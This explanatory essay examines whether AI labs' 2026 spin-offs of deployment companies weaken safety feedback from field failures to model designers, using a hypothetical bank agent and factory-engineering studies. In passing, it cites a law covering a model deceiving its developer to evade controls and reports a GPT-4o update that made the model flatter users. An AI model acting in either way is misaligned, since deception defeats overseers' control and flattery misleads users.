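# Does Separating AI Deployment from Research Weaken Safety Feedback from Real-World Use?

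## What is being separated, and what counts as safety feedback?

At a company that develops large AI models, researchers train a model and build the safeguards around it, while other staff set up the finished model for the businesses that buy it. This usually takes more than selling access, because a bank or a hospital will want the model connected to its own records, rules and software. An engineer who does this work from inside the customer's organization is called a forward deployed engineer, and is often the first person from the developer's side to see the model go wrong in real use.

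In May 2026, two leading developers each set up a separate company, with outside investors, for deployment work. Anthropic announced its company in *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026), and OpenAI (2026) announced another a week later. This arrangement raises the safety question of whether the failures customers run into still reach the people who train the models.

### A failure at a bank

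According to American Banker's *Goldman equips AI agents to do trade accounting, onboarding*, engineers from Goldman Sachs and Anthropic sat with the bank's specialists, watched how they worked, and built AI agents for trade accounting and for the identity and ownership checks the bank makes before it takes on a corporate client. An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks on its own through software tools. One small decision these agents make is whether a client's spouse who owns part of the same company needs a separate check.

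Suppose, as a hypothetical, that an engineer at such a bank finds that in a few files out of every thousand the agent overlooks the co-owner and approves a client it should have refused. The engineer adds a rule outside the model that blocks approval until every name in the ownership register has a completed check. The wrong approvals stop, and the project stays on schedule.

This is sound practice, and an analyst at the research firm Forrester recommended programmatic checks of this sort in comments to American Banker. It is also a workaround, because it lets work continue without fixing the cause. The engineer's manager probably learns of it, and perhaps the bank's risk staff do too. A second bank that runs the same model without the extra rule may have the same gap without knowing it.

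### Field failures, designers and safety feedback

A field failure is a fault or harmful behaviour that appears after a product leaves the place that developed it, such as the agent's wrong approvals. Designers are the people who can change the product, which in an AI lab means those who train the models and build their safeguards. The engineer at the bank is not a designer in this sense, because they changed the agent's surroundings but not the model. Safety feedback is information about field failures that could cause harm, if it reaches a designer.

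The word "could" makes this definition broader than most official ones. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) counts an event as an AI incident only if harm follows, and calls an event that could plausibly lead to harm a "hazard". *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares current definitions and finds that the European Union's AI Act also bases "serious incident" mainly on harm that has already happened. California's SB 53 covers some events before any harm occurs, notably when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

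A wrong approval that an engineer catches before the client moves any money is a near miss, and it would probably meet none of these legal tests. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries routinely collect near misses, while AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. A definition of safety feedback that required harm would exclude these reports, which designers can learn from before any harm occurs.

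### Six steps from failure to remedy

For the model itself to improve, someone has to notice the failure, record it, pass it on, diagnose it, change the product and tell the field. Any of these steps can be missed, and missing an early one makes the later ones impossible.

In the bank, a person noticed the badly checked client, and automated monitoring probably would not have. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes automated monitoring that looks for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and signs of stolen credentials. A badly checked client resembles none of these. Any flags the monitoring does raise go to the customer's own staff. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents. Cloud services are different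 from bank agents, but the figure gives some idea of how much a vendor would miss if nobody on site reported problems.

A record that reads only "agent approved the wrong client" is close to useless to an investigator. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what an investigator needs: activity logs, which show what the user asked and what the agent did and reasoned; system documentation and access; and information about the tools the agent used. Much of this does not last. By default, OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs of business traffic for up to 30 days. Customers approved for zero data retention, a contract term under which the vendor does not store inputs and outputs, can have their content excluded from those logs. An engineer who spots the pattern in the sixth week would usually have only the bank's own logs.

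The report must then pass from one group to another, and at each handover somebody has to decide whether it is worth forwarding and whether they are free to forward it, neither of which is obvious. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, drew on three workshops with developers, deployers and outside evaluators. Participants asked which findings should go up the supply chain and which down, and where to report strange model behaviour as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. The literature it reviews adds a legal obstacle, since a vendor's privacy commitments to business customers may forbid sharing the logs that would explain the failure.

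Distance between the field and the lab arguably does the most harm to diagnosis. Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of agent incidents into system factors (training data, learning methods, standing instructions, the code around the model), contextual factors (the task, the tools, the information available) and cognitive errors (breakdowns in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts). Each category offers a plausible explanation for the bank's incident. Training may have rewarded the agent for closing files. The ownership register may have rejected queries at busy hours, so that the agent decided without it. Or the agent may have read both names and taken them for one person, though something in the training or the context would have to explain that error. The engineer can test the explanation involving the register but cannot examine the training, and the designers are in the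 opposite position. Unless they talk, the cause may stay unknown, and sometimes even a developer with full access cannot identify it. When an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users in April 2025, the company could say only that changes which had looked beneficial individually may have caused the problem in combination.

If the cause is in training, the designers can add examples of shared ownership or alter a safeguard, which benefits every customer. They must also tell customers about the change, because the second bank needs to recheck clients it has already approved and the first needs to know whether its extra rule is still necessary. Sidhu and colleagues observe that the European Commission's reporting template includes an incident's end date but does not make clear whether that means the day the harm stopped or the day someone repaired the system. At the first bank, those days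 may be months apart, because the harm ends when the engineer adds the rule but the fault remains in the model.

### Four degrees of separation

How many handovers there are, and how difficult each one is, depends on who employs the engineer. The bank matters less because its position hardly varies. It answers to its regulator for the approvals whichever company built the agent, so it has a strong reason to stop the error but little reason to tell the lab.

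The engineer may work on **another team** at the same company as the designers, perhaps under the same executive. OpenAI's in-house group of forward deployed engineers works roughly like this. In *Inside OpenAI’s Forward Deployed Engineer Role*, Ojstersek (2026) interviewed the group's head, Colin Jarvis, who said it had grown from two people to about 140 and sits between the sales organization and the product and research teams. OpenAI's *Forward Deployed Engineer*, a job advertisement for the London office, lists three measures of success: adoption in production, measurable effect on the customer's work, and feedback that changes product and model plans. Engineers therefore get credit for such feedback. The advertisement lists no duty to report incidents, though job advertisements rarely list every duty. The same company holds whatever customer data the contract allows and has a developer's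 legal duties.

**Another division.** A division has its own head, budget and revenue target. If the engineer wants two days to write up the failure and the head of deployment wants those days for the next customer, the only person able to overrule that choice may be the chief executive. The legal position stays the same, because this is still one company, and data access remains a matter of internal permissions. (This is an inference from how large firms generally work, not an observation of an AI lab.)

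**A subsidiary with outside shareholders** adds a second board and a second set of owners, and the parent steers it through its shareholding instead of managing it directly. Incentives also change, though it is hard to say in which direction. SiliconANGLE (2026) relayed an Axios report that OpenAI had pledged the outside backers of its deployment company a minimum return of 17.5%, with a cap on profits. Under such a pledge, every hour that engineers spend away from paying work has a financial cost. But OpenAI is responsible for meeting the pledge and also gains when its models improve, so it has some reason to protect the time for reporting.

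Staffing may matter more. Jarvis told Ojstersek that OpenAI means to keep the in-house group small and focused on insights for product and research, while the subsidiary, already at about 200 people, keeps growing to serve customers. If that continues, most of the engineers who see failures will work in a company that exists mainly to deliver projects. The customer may also sign its contract with the subsidiary, which could then share records with the lab only as the contract allows. With two legal entities involved, it can be unclear which one developed, provided or deployed the system, and therefore which one a reporting law binds.

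**An independent partner or cloud reseller.** Here the lab and the company deploying its model have no common owner. A consultancy that builds the bank's agent wants to keep the bank as a client and may well install a rival lab's model next year. A reseller can separate the lab from the customer even more completely. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to many developers' models through its Bedrock service, and according to AWS, those developers have no access to its logs, customers' prompts or the models' answers. For Anthropic's Claude Fable models, AWS's *Data retention* states that AWS keeps the traffic for up to 30 days and may have its own staff review it, without passing it to Anthropic. For most OpenAI models, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* states that AWS stores only traffic that an automated classifier has flagged, so AWS would very likely have no record of the bank's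 wrong approvals.

Data-sharing terms can change quickly. When Claude Fable 5 arrived on Bedrock in June 2026, AWS required customers to agree to share data with the model's developer before using it. AWS now treats that as a legacy setting and shares no data. The companies and their relationship stayed the same throughout, which suggests that access to data depends on the contract at least as much as on organizational structure.

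OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a version of zero data retention in which the company's staff cannot read a customer's content even after an automated system has flagged it. Under those terms, a bank could buy directly from the lab and work with the lab's own engineers, and the lab's designers would still have no logs. They could learn of a wrong approval almost only through the engineer at the bank, so it would matter a good deal whom that engineer worked for.

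### Commercial feedback is a different thing

Field engineers also send back a lot of feedback unrelated to safety, such as reports of missing features, slow responses, or low accuracy on some type of document. Jarvis gave Ojstersek an example from Japan, where a model a customer was using to move old software to newer technology kept making simple mistakes. The team told the researchers which kinds of conversion from the programming language COBOL to Java were going wrong and asked for more training data on them.

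Several things help a message like the COBOL request reach research. The project stalls without a fix, so the customer keeps asking. The mistake recurs and is easy to demonstrate, and engineers can describe it without revealing the customer's secrets. None of this is true of the wrong approval. The customer has a workaround and no longer cares about a fix, a proper report would contain clients' identity papers, and writing one may amount to admitting that earlier approvals broke the rules. The same engineer could easily send the COBOL request to contacts in research and never mention the approvals to them.

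The reverse can also happen. Under the zero-retention system that OpenAI was testing in August 2026, the lab receives only the category and severity of a suspected misuse, not the content. It might then learn within hours that an account shows signs of a cyberattack, but not what the same customer thinks of the model's accuracy.

Some failures are of both kinds. The engineer might report the approvals as weak accuracy on companies with several owners, and the designers might fix the problem. But they would weigh the report against every other accuracy request, and nobody reading it would learn that the errors let in clients the bank should have turned away. So even good evidence from a lab that field engineers influence its product plans does not show that safety feedback reaches its designers.

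### The claim under test

The worry about separation can be stated as a testable claim. If deployment work moves out of the organization that trains the model, while the product and customers stay the same, the designers will learn of fewer field failures that could cause harm, learn of them later, or receive less detailed reports. Each of these effects is measurable in principle. One could take the failures that customers have found and patched, count how many appear in the lab's own records, measure the time from discovery to the report's arrival, and check each report for the logs, system documentation and tool information that Ezell and colleagues call for. If none of these measures got worse after a split, the claim would be false.

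The hard part of this comparison is holding the customers constant. A new deployment company with hundreds of engineers will enter many more businesses than the lab reached before, so the number of reports could rise even while a larger share of failures goes unreported. A lab might also change its data terms in the same months, as AWS did, and the effect of the new terms would then look like an effect of the split. The claim also covers only whether full and prompt reports reach the designers. If a lab receives such a report and ignores it, separation did not cause that problem. No published study appears to have made this comparison inside an AI lab. The documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and AWS are direct evidence of rules and intentions, but they are weak evidence of how many failures get reported to the designers.

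## How have AI labs split off deployment, and what links remain?

OpenAI announced the OpenAI Deployment Company, or DeployCo, on May 11, 2026. OpenAI owns a majority of the company and controls it. Nineteen outside partners joined, led by the private equity firm TPG. They include investment firms, consultancies and systems integrators (companies that fit software into large organizations). DeployCo started with more than $4 billion for expansion and acquisitions. Its first acquisition was to be Tomoro, a consultancy with about 150 engineers and deployment specialists that had built AI systems for clients such as the supermarket chain Tesco and the airline Virgin Atlantic.

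OpenAI called DeployCo both a "standalone business unit", free to set its own pace and way of working, and "an extension of OpenAI" that keeps customers close to the research, product and in-house deployment teams. Cooley, the law firm that advised OpenAI, called it a "private-equity backed joint venture" in *OpenAI Forms New Joint Venture, OpenAI Deployment Company, and Acquires Tomoro* (2026). Cooley's term probably fits the legal facts best, since Quartz (2026), relaying earlier reports by Reuters and the Financial Times, described a separate Delaware company with its own outside shareholders. A report from a DeployCo engineer to an OpenAI researcher therefore crosses a corporate boundary, however closely the two may work together.

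Most of the benefits OpenAI promised from the connection flow from the lab to the customer. DeployCo's engineers will know how the models are expected to develop, so they can build systems that improve when the next model arrives. OpenAI also expects both companies to learn from the work, but the lessons it mentions are "solution patterns", meaning ways of building that worked for one customer and might work for another. The extra rule at the hypothetical bank is a good solution pattern. DeployCo might add it at ten more banks within a month and make all ten safer, but the model would still overlook co-owners at an eleventh bank without the rule.

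In July 2026, DeployCo agreed to buy Northslope, an AI firm whose founders came from Palantir, the data company that pioneered forward deployed engineering. According to Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope*, the deal would bring the total to hundreds of engineers if regulators approve it. 赵, in *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立“FDE公司”*, a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report, writes that some of OpenAI's in-house engineers will move to DeployCo temporarily while it expands, and that DeployCo's chief technology officer, Arnaud Fournier, used to lead such engineers at OpenAI.

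These loans could matter more for safety feedback than any part of the ownership structure. An engineer on loan knows which researcher works on which part of the model, and later takes what they saw back to the lab. But engineers on loan are likely to be a minority of DeployCo's staff. If all of Tomoro's staff joined, they would make up about three quarters of the 200 people DeployCo had in August, and most of them have presumably never worked alongside the people who train the models.

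### One group to learn, another to deliver

Colin Jarvis, the head of the in-house group, gave that August figure and also explained to Ojstersek why OpenAI wanted a second organization. The in-house group began in 2025 to learn what customers did with the models, and its engineers kept running into the same problems at different companies. OpenAI set up DeployCo to deal with those problems in volume. DeployCo's goal, in Ojstersek's paraphrase, is "entirely to help solve customer problems".

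The job is usually defined so that one person serves both purposes. Orosz (2025), in *What are Forward Deployed Engineers, and why are they so in demand?*, describes an engineer who alternates between customers' teams and the vendor's core product teams. An engineer who works at a bank in the spring and on the product in the summer needs no reporting procedure to tell the product team what went wrong at the bank, because they are now part of that team.

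OpenAI's in-house group still works in roughly this way. OpenAI's job advertisement *Technical Deployment Lead, Forward Deployed Engineering (FDE)* describes turning "raw customer signal into shipped software", and a platform team inside the group has the task of spreading the group's results into OpenAI's products. *Manager, Forward Deployed Engineering*, another OpenAI advertisement, adds that engineers should look for reusable patterns that shape the platform. These advertisements show what OpenAI wants from the group more than what the group achieves, but they do show that someone is assigned to bring what it learns from customers back to the company.

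The division of purpose also affects which failures each group sees. New and unusual projects go to the in-house group, whose job is to learn, while a growing number of familiar projects go to DeployCo, whose job is to deliver. Many harmful faults are rare, so a group with more customers is more likely to find them. If a fault appears at one customer in fifty, a group that works with 30 customers has about a 45% chance of encountering it (1 − 0.98³⁰), while a company that works with 300 is almost certain to. Thirty is a plausible load for the in-house group, since Jarvis has said the usual team is one to five engineers per customer. The 300 is a guess at how many customers DeployCo might have in a year or two. If DeployCo grows as planned and the in-house group stays small, the engineers most likely to encounter a rare fault will be those with the least responsibility for telling a researcher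 about it.

Jarvis told Ojstersek that engineers should ideally make themselves unnecessary, and that if a customer needs them again for the same problem, they probably did not solve it completely the first time. This is a sensible standard for consulting, but it means the vendor may have nobody on site when a fault appears six months later. It could also make a recurring fault look like the engineer's poor work when the cause is in the model, which gives the engineer a small reason to patch it without reporting it.

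An engineer can greatly improve an AI tool without changing the underlying model. The Spanish bank BBVA had spent months building a tool to analyse credit risk when an OpenAI engineer joined the project, according to 赵. The engineer proposed having some AI agents check the output of others, and this design raised accuracy from under 60% to 80%. A researcher would want to know what the agents had been getting wrong without those checks, but the bank had little need to find out once it had a much better tool.

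There is still a reasonable case for the division. The in-house engineers turn a customer's problem into a precise request for training data, as in the COBOL case. Few people can do that well, and researchers might learn more from a small group with this skill than from several hundred engineers who each send in their latest frustrations. DeployCo's engineers could report to the in-house group, which would pick out what matters and put it into terms researchers can use. This would add a handover but make the reports more useful. It would also require DeployCo's engineers to spend time telling the in-house group what they find, which is not part of the purpose Jarvis gave for their company.

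### Anthropic's venture

Anthropic announced its own enterprise AI services company, initially unnamed, on May 4, 2026, with the investment firms Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs. Its backers, which also include General Atlantic, Apollo Global Management and Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, committed about $1.5 billion, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Lichtenberg's *Anthropic takes shot at consulting industry in joint venture* (2026). Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company with Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman* (2026) describes the intended customers as mid-sized organizations such as community banks, manufacturers and regional health systems.

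Since July 15, 2026, the company has been called Ode with Anthropic. Its chief executive is Chris Taylor and its chief technology officer is Eddie Siegel (Hellman & Friedman, 2026). The two founded and held the same posts at Fractional AI, an AI services firm that was acquired in May to form the core of the new company. Ode had 100 engineers around its launch, according to MarketScale, and a Blackstone executive compared them to special forces rather than a large army of deployed engineers. Hornstein, in *Anthropic’s Enterprise AI Venture Buys Consultancy*, reported Ode's first acquisition after the launch.

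Fractional AI's 11-month partnership with OpenAI ended with the acquisition. Ode's senior people therefore learned the trade on several developers' models. They call their approach "Claude-first", after Anthropic's Claude models, but still use rival models where Claude does not suit the task (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic and Blackstone launch Ode, an AI implementation firm*).

This gives an Ode engineer a remedy that OpenAI did not mention for DeployCo. If Claude keeps overlooking co-owners at a bank, the engineer can move that step to another developer's model. The customer is then satisfied, and Anthropic may see only a slight drop in the bank's usage. Being able to switch models could also produce unusually good evidence, because an engineer who has run two models on the same files can tell Anthropic that Claude fails on a case a competitor's model handles correctly. That makes it much less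 likely that the bank's data or software is to blame. Whether Anthropic gets this comparison depends on whether the engineer has a reason to report it.

### Ownership and staff

OpenAI can give DeployCo orders. Besides its majority stake, it was to hold super-voting shares, which carry more votes than ordinary ones, according to Quartz. If OpenAI's leaders required every DeployCo engineer to report any harmful model behaviour, the outside investors would have trouble stopping them.

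Anthropic's power over Ode is less clear. When Anthropic and its partners announced the company, they did not disclose the size of Anthropic's stake, and they present Anthropic as one of several founders. In July, Garvan Doyle, who heads Anthropic's forward deployed engineers in the Americas, described Ode as an addition to Anthropic's "growing ecosystem of partners". Ode was also to join the Claude Partner Network, through which Anthropic works with independent consultancies such as Accenture and Deloitte. If Anthropic holds a minority stake, it would have to obtain safety reports from Ode by contract or persuasion, much as it would from those consultancies.

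On staffing, however, Anthropic has the closer link, because it plans to put its own people into the venture's ordinary work. The partners' joint release, Business Wire's *Anthropic Partners with Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman, and Goldman Sachs*, describes Anthropic's engineers as "embedded directly within" the new firm's team. Anthropic wrote that its Applied AI staff, who help customers build on Claude, would develop systems alongside the firm's engineers. On a project staffed this way, a lab employee sees failures as they happen. OpenAI's loans of staff to DeployCo are temporary, and their stated purpose is to help the company expand.

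But Applied AI engineers do not train models either, so a report must still be passed on at least once more before it reaches a model designer. The ratio may not last, since Ode is hiring to meet what Taylor calls enormous demand, and Anthropic would have to keep adding people to stay present on every project. Ode may also have fewer informal contacts at Anthropic than DeployCo has at OpenAI. Ode's two leaders came from outside Anthropic, while DeployCo's chief technology officer came from OpenAI and can presumably contact former colleagues there.

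### Contact with research

Both labs promise contact between the deployment company and their researchers. OpenAI says customers will stay "closely connected" to research. The partners in Ode wrote that its engineers would work "in close coordination" with Anthropic's research and product teams, because Claude's abilities change every month or even every week and the systems that customers build on it have to keep up. This explains why researchers should warn engineers about what is coming, but not why engineers should tell researchers what went wrong, although people who talk regularly will probably do some of both.

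By July the description had become narrower. MarketScale described close coordination with Anthropic's applied AI team to find where the technology can be useful, and Hellman & Friedman's release that month places Anthropic engineers in the company's core but doesn't mention research. The wording of press material is weak evidence, but neither lab has given enough detail for an outsider to judge the contact, such as how often the two sides meet or who attends.

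### What the investors want

Axios' *OpenAI launches AI consulting arm valued at $14 billion* (2026) reported a guaranteed return and a profit cap for DeployCo's investors, neither of which was in OpenAI's announcement. Quartz had earlier reported the return as 17.5% a year over five years, or $700 million a year on $4 billion. If the return compounds, OpenAI would have to ensure that the investors' $4 billion grew to nearly $9 billion by the end of the fifth year.

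Such terms make the investors resemble lenders. Their earnings are capped even in a very good year, and they lose nothing in a poor one as long as OpenAI can pay. They therefore have less reason than ordinary shareholders to object if engineers spend an afternoon a week writing up failures. The financial pressure falls on OpenAI, which also has the votes to set DeployCo's priorities. OpenAI could use those votes to protect time for reporting, or to push for more billable work because $700 million a year is a lot for a company of a few hundred people to generate. The published terms do not determine which it will do.

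Neither Ode's partners nor Lichtenberg mentions a comparable promise to Ode's backers, who presumably carry the usual risk of owning a business. These backers also own some of Ode's first customers, and Patrick Healy, the chief executive of Hellman & Friedman, said the near-term value to those companies was "substantial". An investor who owns both the engineering firm and the customer loses money when the customer has a failure, so it wants the failure fixed. An investor with dozens of such companies might also notice that several have the same problem with the same model, a pattern no engineer at a single site could see. TPG and the other private equity firms behind DeployCo are in a similar position, since DeployCo's investment and consulting partners sponsor more than 2,000 businesses. But an owner can have the fault fixed at each company without ever reporting it to the lab.

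How Ode charges may influence its engineers more directly than who owns it. According to The Information's *Anthropic’s PE-Backed Venture, Ode, Pushes to Get Paid for AI Results*, the company wants its fees to depend on outcomes. Suppose the bank pays for each client file completed without human help. Ode would then lose money whenever its agent stalled on a difficult file, so its engineers would look for the cause and go to Anthropic's research group if necessary. But if the agent wrongly approved a few clients in every thousand, Ode would lose nothing until somebody noticed, and a written report of those errors might give the bank grounds to withhold payment. If the fee fell for every wrong approval, Ode would instead have a reason to find and fix the errors. Payment by results therefore encourages safety feedback only on the harms that the contract counts.

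Some owners are also customers. BBVA is a founding partner of DeployCo. Axios noted that Goldman Sachs is the only investor in both ventures. Anthropic's engineers helped build the bank's agents for accounting and client checks. A bank that is both an owner and a customer can take a complaint about a model to the venture's other owners, which an ordinary customer cannot do, but it may prefer not to tell them about its own compliance errors.

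### Who would have done the work otherwise?

A separate deployment company puts customers further from the model's designers only if the lab's own engineers would otherwise have done the work. Anthropic says that systems integrators already lead deployments at the world's largest enterprises and that its new venture, Ode, is for companies without the staff to build such systems themselves. A community bank without that staff would probably never have had an Anthropic engineer on site. Its realistic alternatives were a local consultancy or no agent at all, and Ode brings it closer to the lab than either would.

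DeployCo is a harder case because its effect depends on who would otherwise have served its customers. It was still choosing the first of them in the summer, and 赵 writes that companies with a long-standing relationship with OpenAI would have priority. Some of these may already have worked with the in-house group, whose engineers get credit for feedback that changes the product. If such a company's next project goes to DeployCo, the customer and the model stay the same but the engineers have a different employer, which is the situation that raises the worry about separation. Other customers would have gone to a consultancy. OpenAI is putting $150 million into a partner network that includes Boston Consulting Group, Bain and Accenture, and a company that chooses DeployCo over one of those will be closer to OpenAI's researchers.

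The same deployment company can therefore shorten the path for some customers and lengthen it for others. OpenAI could easily count how many DeployCo customers had previously worked with its in-house engineers, and that number would be better evidence of the split's effect than the ownership terms are.

### Where a safety report would go

Neither lab named a channel for reporting safety failures when it launched its company, nor did Hellman & Friedman in its July release on Ode. This is weak evidence that channels are missing, because companies write launch announcements for customers and investors. A staff handbook or an agreement between the lab and its company could contain an unpublished reporting procedure. A law or a customer's contract may also require the company to report some failures to the lab.

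It is unclear from the announcements whether all of a deployment company's engineers would know what to do about a problem like the wrong approvals at the bank. An engineer on loan from OpenAI who found them could probably write to the same colleagues as before, whether or not DeployCo has a procedure. An engineer who arrived with Tomoro has a manager at DeployCo and a client at the bank, but may not know anyone who trained the model. Without a formal channel, that engineer might have no way to reach the model's designers, and the number of engineers in that position rises with every firm that DeployCo or Ode buys.

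### Google's move in the other direction

Google had reorganized the opposite way. In October 2024 it moved the team behind its public chatbot, the Gemini app, into Google DeepMind, the research laboratory that develops the Gemini models, partly, it said, to get faster feedback. Google's managers evidently believed that separating the two teams had slowed feedback. They knew both teams well, but they were explaining a decision they had already made, and they published no measurements of feedback before and after the move.

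The comparison with OpenAI and Anthropic is also loose. An app team runs one product for a very large number of users and can see much of what happens in it, whereas a forward deployed engineer works on a different system at every customer, often with records that the lab may not see. A company can move the first kind of work closer to research while building up the second elsewhere, and Google seems to be interested in both. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google turn to deployment engineers* (Liang, 2026) lists it among the companies now turning to forward deployed engineers. Microsoft also has a $2.5 billion programme with 6,000 specialists, according to the news site that published 赵. Amazon recently announced plans for its own forward deployed engineers.

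## Why do designers need contact with the place of use?

Two older studies of factory equipment help explain why distance between designers and users might slow feedback, as Google's managers believed it did. Eric von Hippel and Marcie Tyre of MIT traced 27 problems with two new machines that a large computer manufacturer had built for its own factories.

*How "Learning by Doing" is Done* (von Hippel and Tyre, 1995) examined 27 problems with two machines that helped to assemble circuit boards. One machine used a laser to check the dots of solder paste that would hold the components in place, and the other was a robot arm with a camera that set the components on those dots. Separate engineering groups had designed the machines, and each was first installed in a different factory. Of the 27 problems, 22 surprised both users and designers. Users or designers had known about the other five before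 installation and had left them for later.

### Surprises on the factory floor

The robot arm found its position by detecting metal patterns on each board's surface. This worked well in the laboratory, where the designers tested it on green sample boards from the factory, but it sometimes failed in the factory itself. Engineers who came to investigate found that it failed on light yellow boards. The factory's staff had always known that boards varied in colour, but they did not know this would interest the designers, and the designers had not thought to ask.

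Von Hippel and Tyre call this kind of discovery "interference finding", and they borrow a comparison from the design theorist Christopher Alexander to explain it. To make a metal surface perfectly flat, an engineer rubs it against an inked block that is already flat. The ink marks the high spots, so the engineer does not have to guess where they are. Running a machine in a factory similarly exposes mismatches between the two by causing visible malfunctions. All 22 surprises were found this way, and factory staff were always the first to notice.

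In 15 of the 22 cases, the information that could have prevented the problem already existed when the engineers were designing the machine. They lacked it in five of these cases, including the yellow boards, and in the other ten they had it but did not see that it mattered. For example, they knew the robot arm would press components onto dots of solder paste, but in the laboratory they used adhesive tape instead because solder would have brought costly rules on hazardous materials. In the factory, the mounds of paste were firm enough to push components sideways.

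These ten cases suggest that giving designers more information from the field is not enough. A circuit board has many properties, including its weight, chemical composition and colour, and the colour became important only when the engineers chose a particular camera and lighting. Before something fails, it is very hard to tell which properties will matter. An AI lab with complete records of a bank's client checks would have much the same difficulty until somebody pointed out a wrong approval.

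The remaining seven surprises came from changes after the machines were installed. In five cases, users had learned from experience that they wanted something different from the machine. In the other two, people working on other parts of the production process made changes that caused problems. In one case, they made the plastic film on the boards slightly thinner, so the inspection machine's laser began to pass through it and reflect off metal layers underneath, which made the measurements unreliable.

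Most of the mismatches present from the start surfaced within a month of installation, while the improvements that came from users' experience followed later. A designer who was there only for the first month would have missed many of those improvements. The same could happen at a bank, which will keep changing its records, rules and software after the deployment engineers leave.

### Seeing the fault in place

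In *The Situated Nature of Adaptive Learning in Organizations*, Tyre and von Hippel (1997) followed the same 27 problems from complaint to repair. Engineers could understand only two of them without seeing something firsthand.

In one case, users complained that the robot arm was "drifting", placing components further and further from their targets. The engineer tried to solve the problem by telephone and concluded that the users were programming the machine incorrectly. They assured him that they were following his instructions, and the problem remained unsolved. When he went to the factory, he immediately saw that two screws on the camera head had come loose.

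The users could easily have checked the screws if he had asked, but he had sealed them with adhesive and had no reason to suspect them. The users did not know enough about the design to connect a loose screw with a misplaced component. Finding the fault required someone on site who knew how the machine should look. A forward deployed engineer has an advantage over those users because they know how the agent fits together, but they may know little about how the lab trained the model.

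The engineers moved between laboratory and factory 61 times, or 2.3 times per problem, and each journey took two to three hours by car. One fault in the inspection machine required seven moves. The engineer ran tests at the factory, took the results to the laboratory, consulted outside experts, and returned with a new test, which also failed to identify the cause. She noticed signs of a worn coupling only when she re-examined the results in the laboratory. The coupling was in the factory, but she needed the laboratory work to know to look at it. This suggests that an engineer who stays permanently at a customer's site may also be at a disadvantage, without the lab's tools and colleagues.

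The engineers observed or experimented in 87% of the visits and developed ideas through substantial discussion with other people in only 13%. If AI work is similar, regular meetings between a lab and its deployment company would replace only a small part of what a visit provides. But Tyre and von Hippel did not count simple requests, directions or statements of fact as discussion, so a user could tell an engineer exactly how often the machine failed without the visit counting as one with discussion. Users also ran the machines, made test parts and judged the results.

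The evidence is also limited to two machines at one company, and because both papers use the same 27 problems, the second does not independently confirm the first. The researchers relied mainly on interviews after the event with each machine's principal user and engineer, though they compared the two accounts and consulted logbooks. They argue that people are more likely to forget a visit than to invent one. The sample contains only problems whose cause someone had found, so it would omit any fault that went unexplained for lack of contact.

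The studies give good reason to think that designers need access to the place of use. But the laboratories and factories belonged to the same company, so the studies did not test whether a separate owner makes that access harder to get. They also did not test how much worse the repairs would have been if the engineers had stayed in the laboratory.

### Sticky information

The engineers' journeys are an example of a general problem. Von Hippel (1994), in *"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving*, calls information "sticky" when it is costly to move to another place in a form a particular person can use. Information can be sticky because nobody can put it into words, as with a swimmer who stays afloat without knowing how. There may also be too much of it, the recipient may lack the background to use it, or the owner may charge for it. Von Hippel cites a study of 26 international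 technology transfers in which moving the know-how took 19% of project costs on average, and as much as 59%.

When important information is sticky, people tend to solve the problem where the information is. When the sticky information is in two places, people go back and forth between them, as the engineers did. If that becomes too expensive, a company can divide the work so that each part needs information from only one place, or it can invest in making the information easier to move.

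Setting up a deployment company divides the work between that company and the lab. Von Hippel gives custom computer chips as an example of such a division. Manufacturers used to design each chip and exchange prototypes with the customer until it was right. Later they made standard chips with unconnected circuits and gave customers software for designing the connections. Each side could then work mostly with what it already knew. Similarly, a lab can train a general model and leave a deployment company to fit it to each bank.

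This works well when a problem clearly belongs to one side, but badly when the fault has causes on both. For example, an agent might overlook co-owners partly because of its training and partly because of how the bank stores ownership records.

Von Hippel also explains why information may move more easily from manufacturer to customer than back. A manufacturer can use the same technical knowledge with every customer, so putting it in a form that is easy to share is worth the expense. What a customer knows about its own circumstances may be useful to the manufacturer only once. This could help explain why OpenAI was more specific about what its deployment engineers would learn from the lab than about what the lab would learn from them. If the same model fault affects many banks, a good report from one helps them all, but the bank that writes it bears the cost and gets only a small part of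 the benefit, so the lab has a stronger reason than any single bank to pay for such reports.

He adds that a boundary between organizations can itself make information harder to move. This part of his argument applies most directly to a corporate split, but he presents it as a reasonable expectation and does not measure the effect.

### Replaying an AI failure from its log

Much of this may not apply to AI agents. The engineer had to drive the robot arm's worn coupling to the laboratory, but a bank can send a log of an agent's actions in seconds. If the designers can reproduce the failure at their own desks, they may not need to visit the bank.

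Software for doing this already exists. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a system that records an agent's calls to the model and other tools, and its choices of what to do next. An engineer can then change the code at one step and replay the run with everything before that step unchanged. In one test incident, a trading agent sold shares worth about $190,000 in response to a request for about $1,000. The replay reproduced the sale with the faulty code and blocked it with the corrected code. The method gave the right result in all six test incidents, but Chawla and Koul constructed the incidents themselves and used a simulated model that always gave the same answer.

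Real models are less predictable. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) explains that a model on a shared server can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, which is supposed to remove randomness, partly because the calculations vary with how many requests the server processes together. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes a fault that could appear on one request and vanish on the next with the same prompt, and that also changed when engineers turned on their debugging tools.

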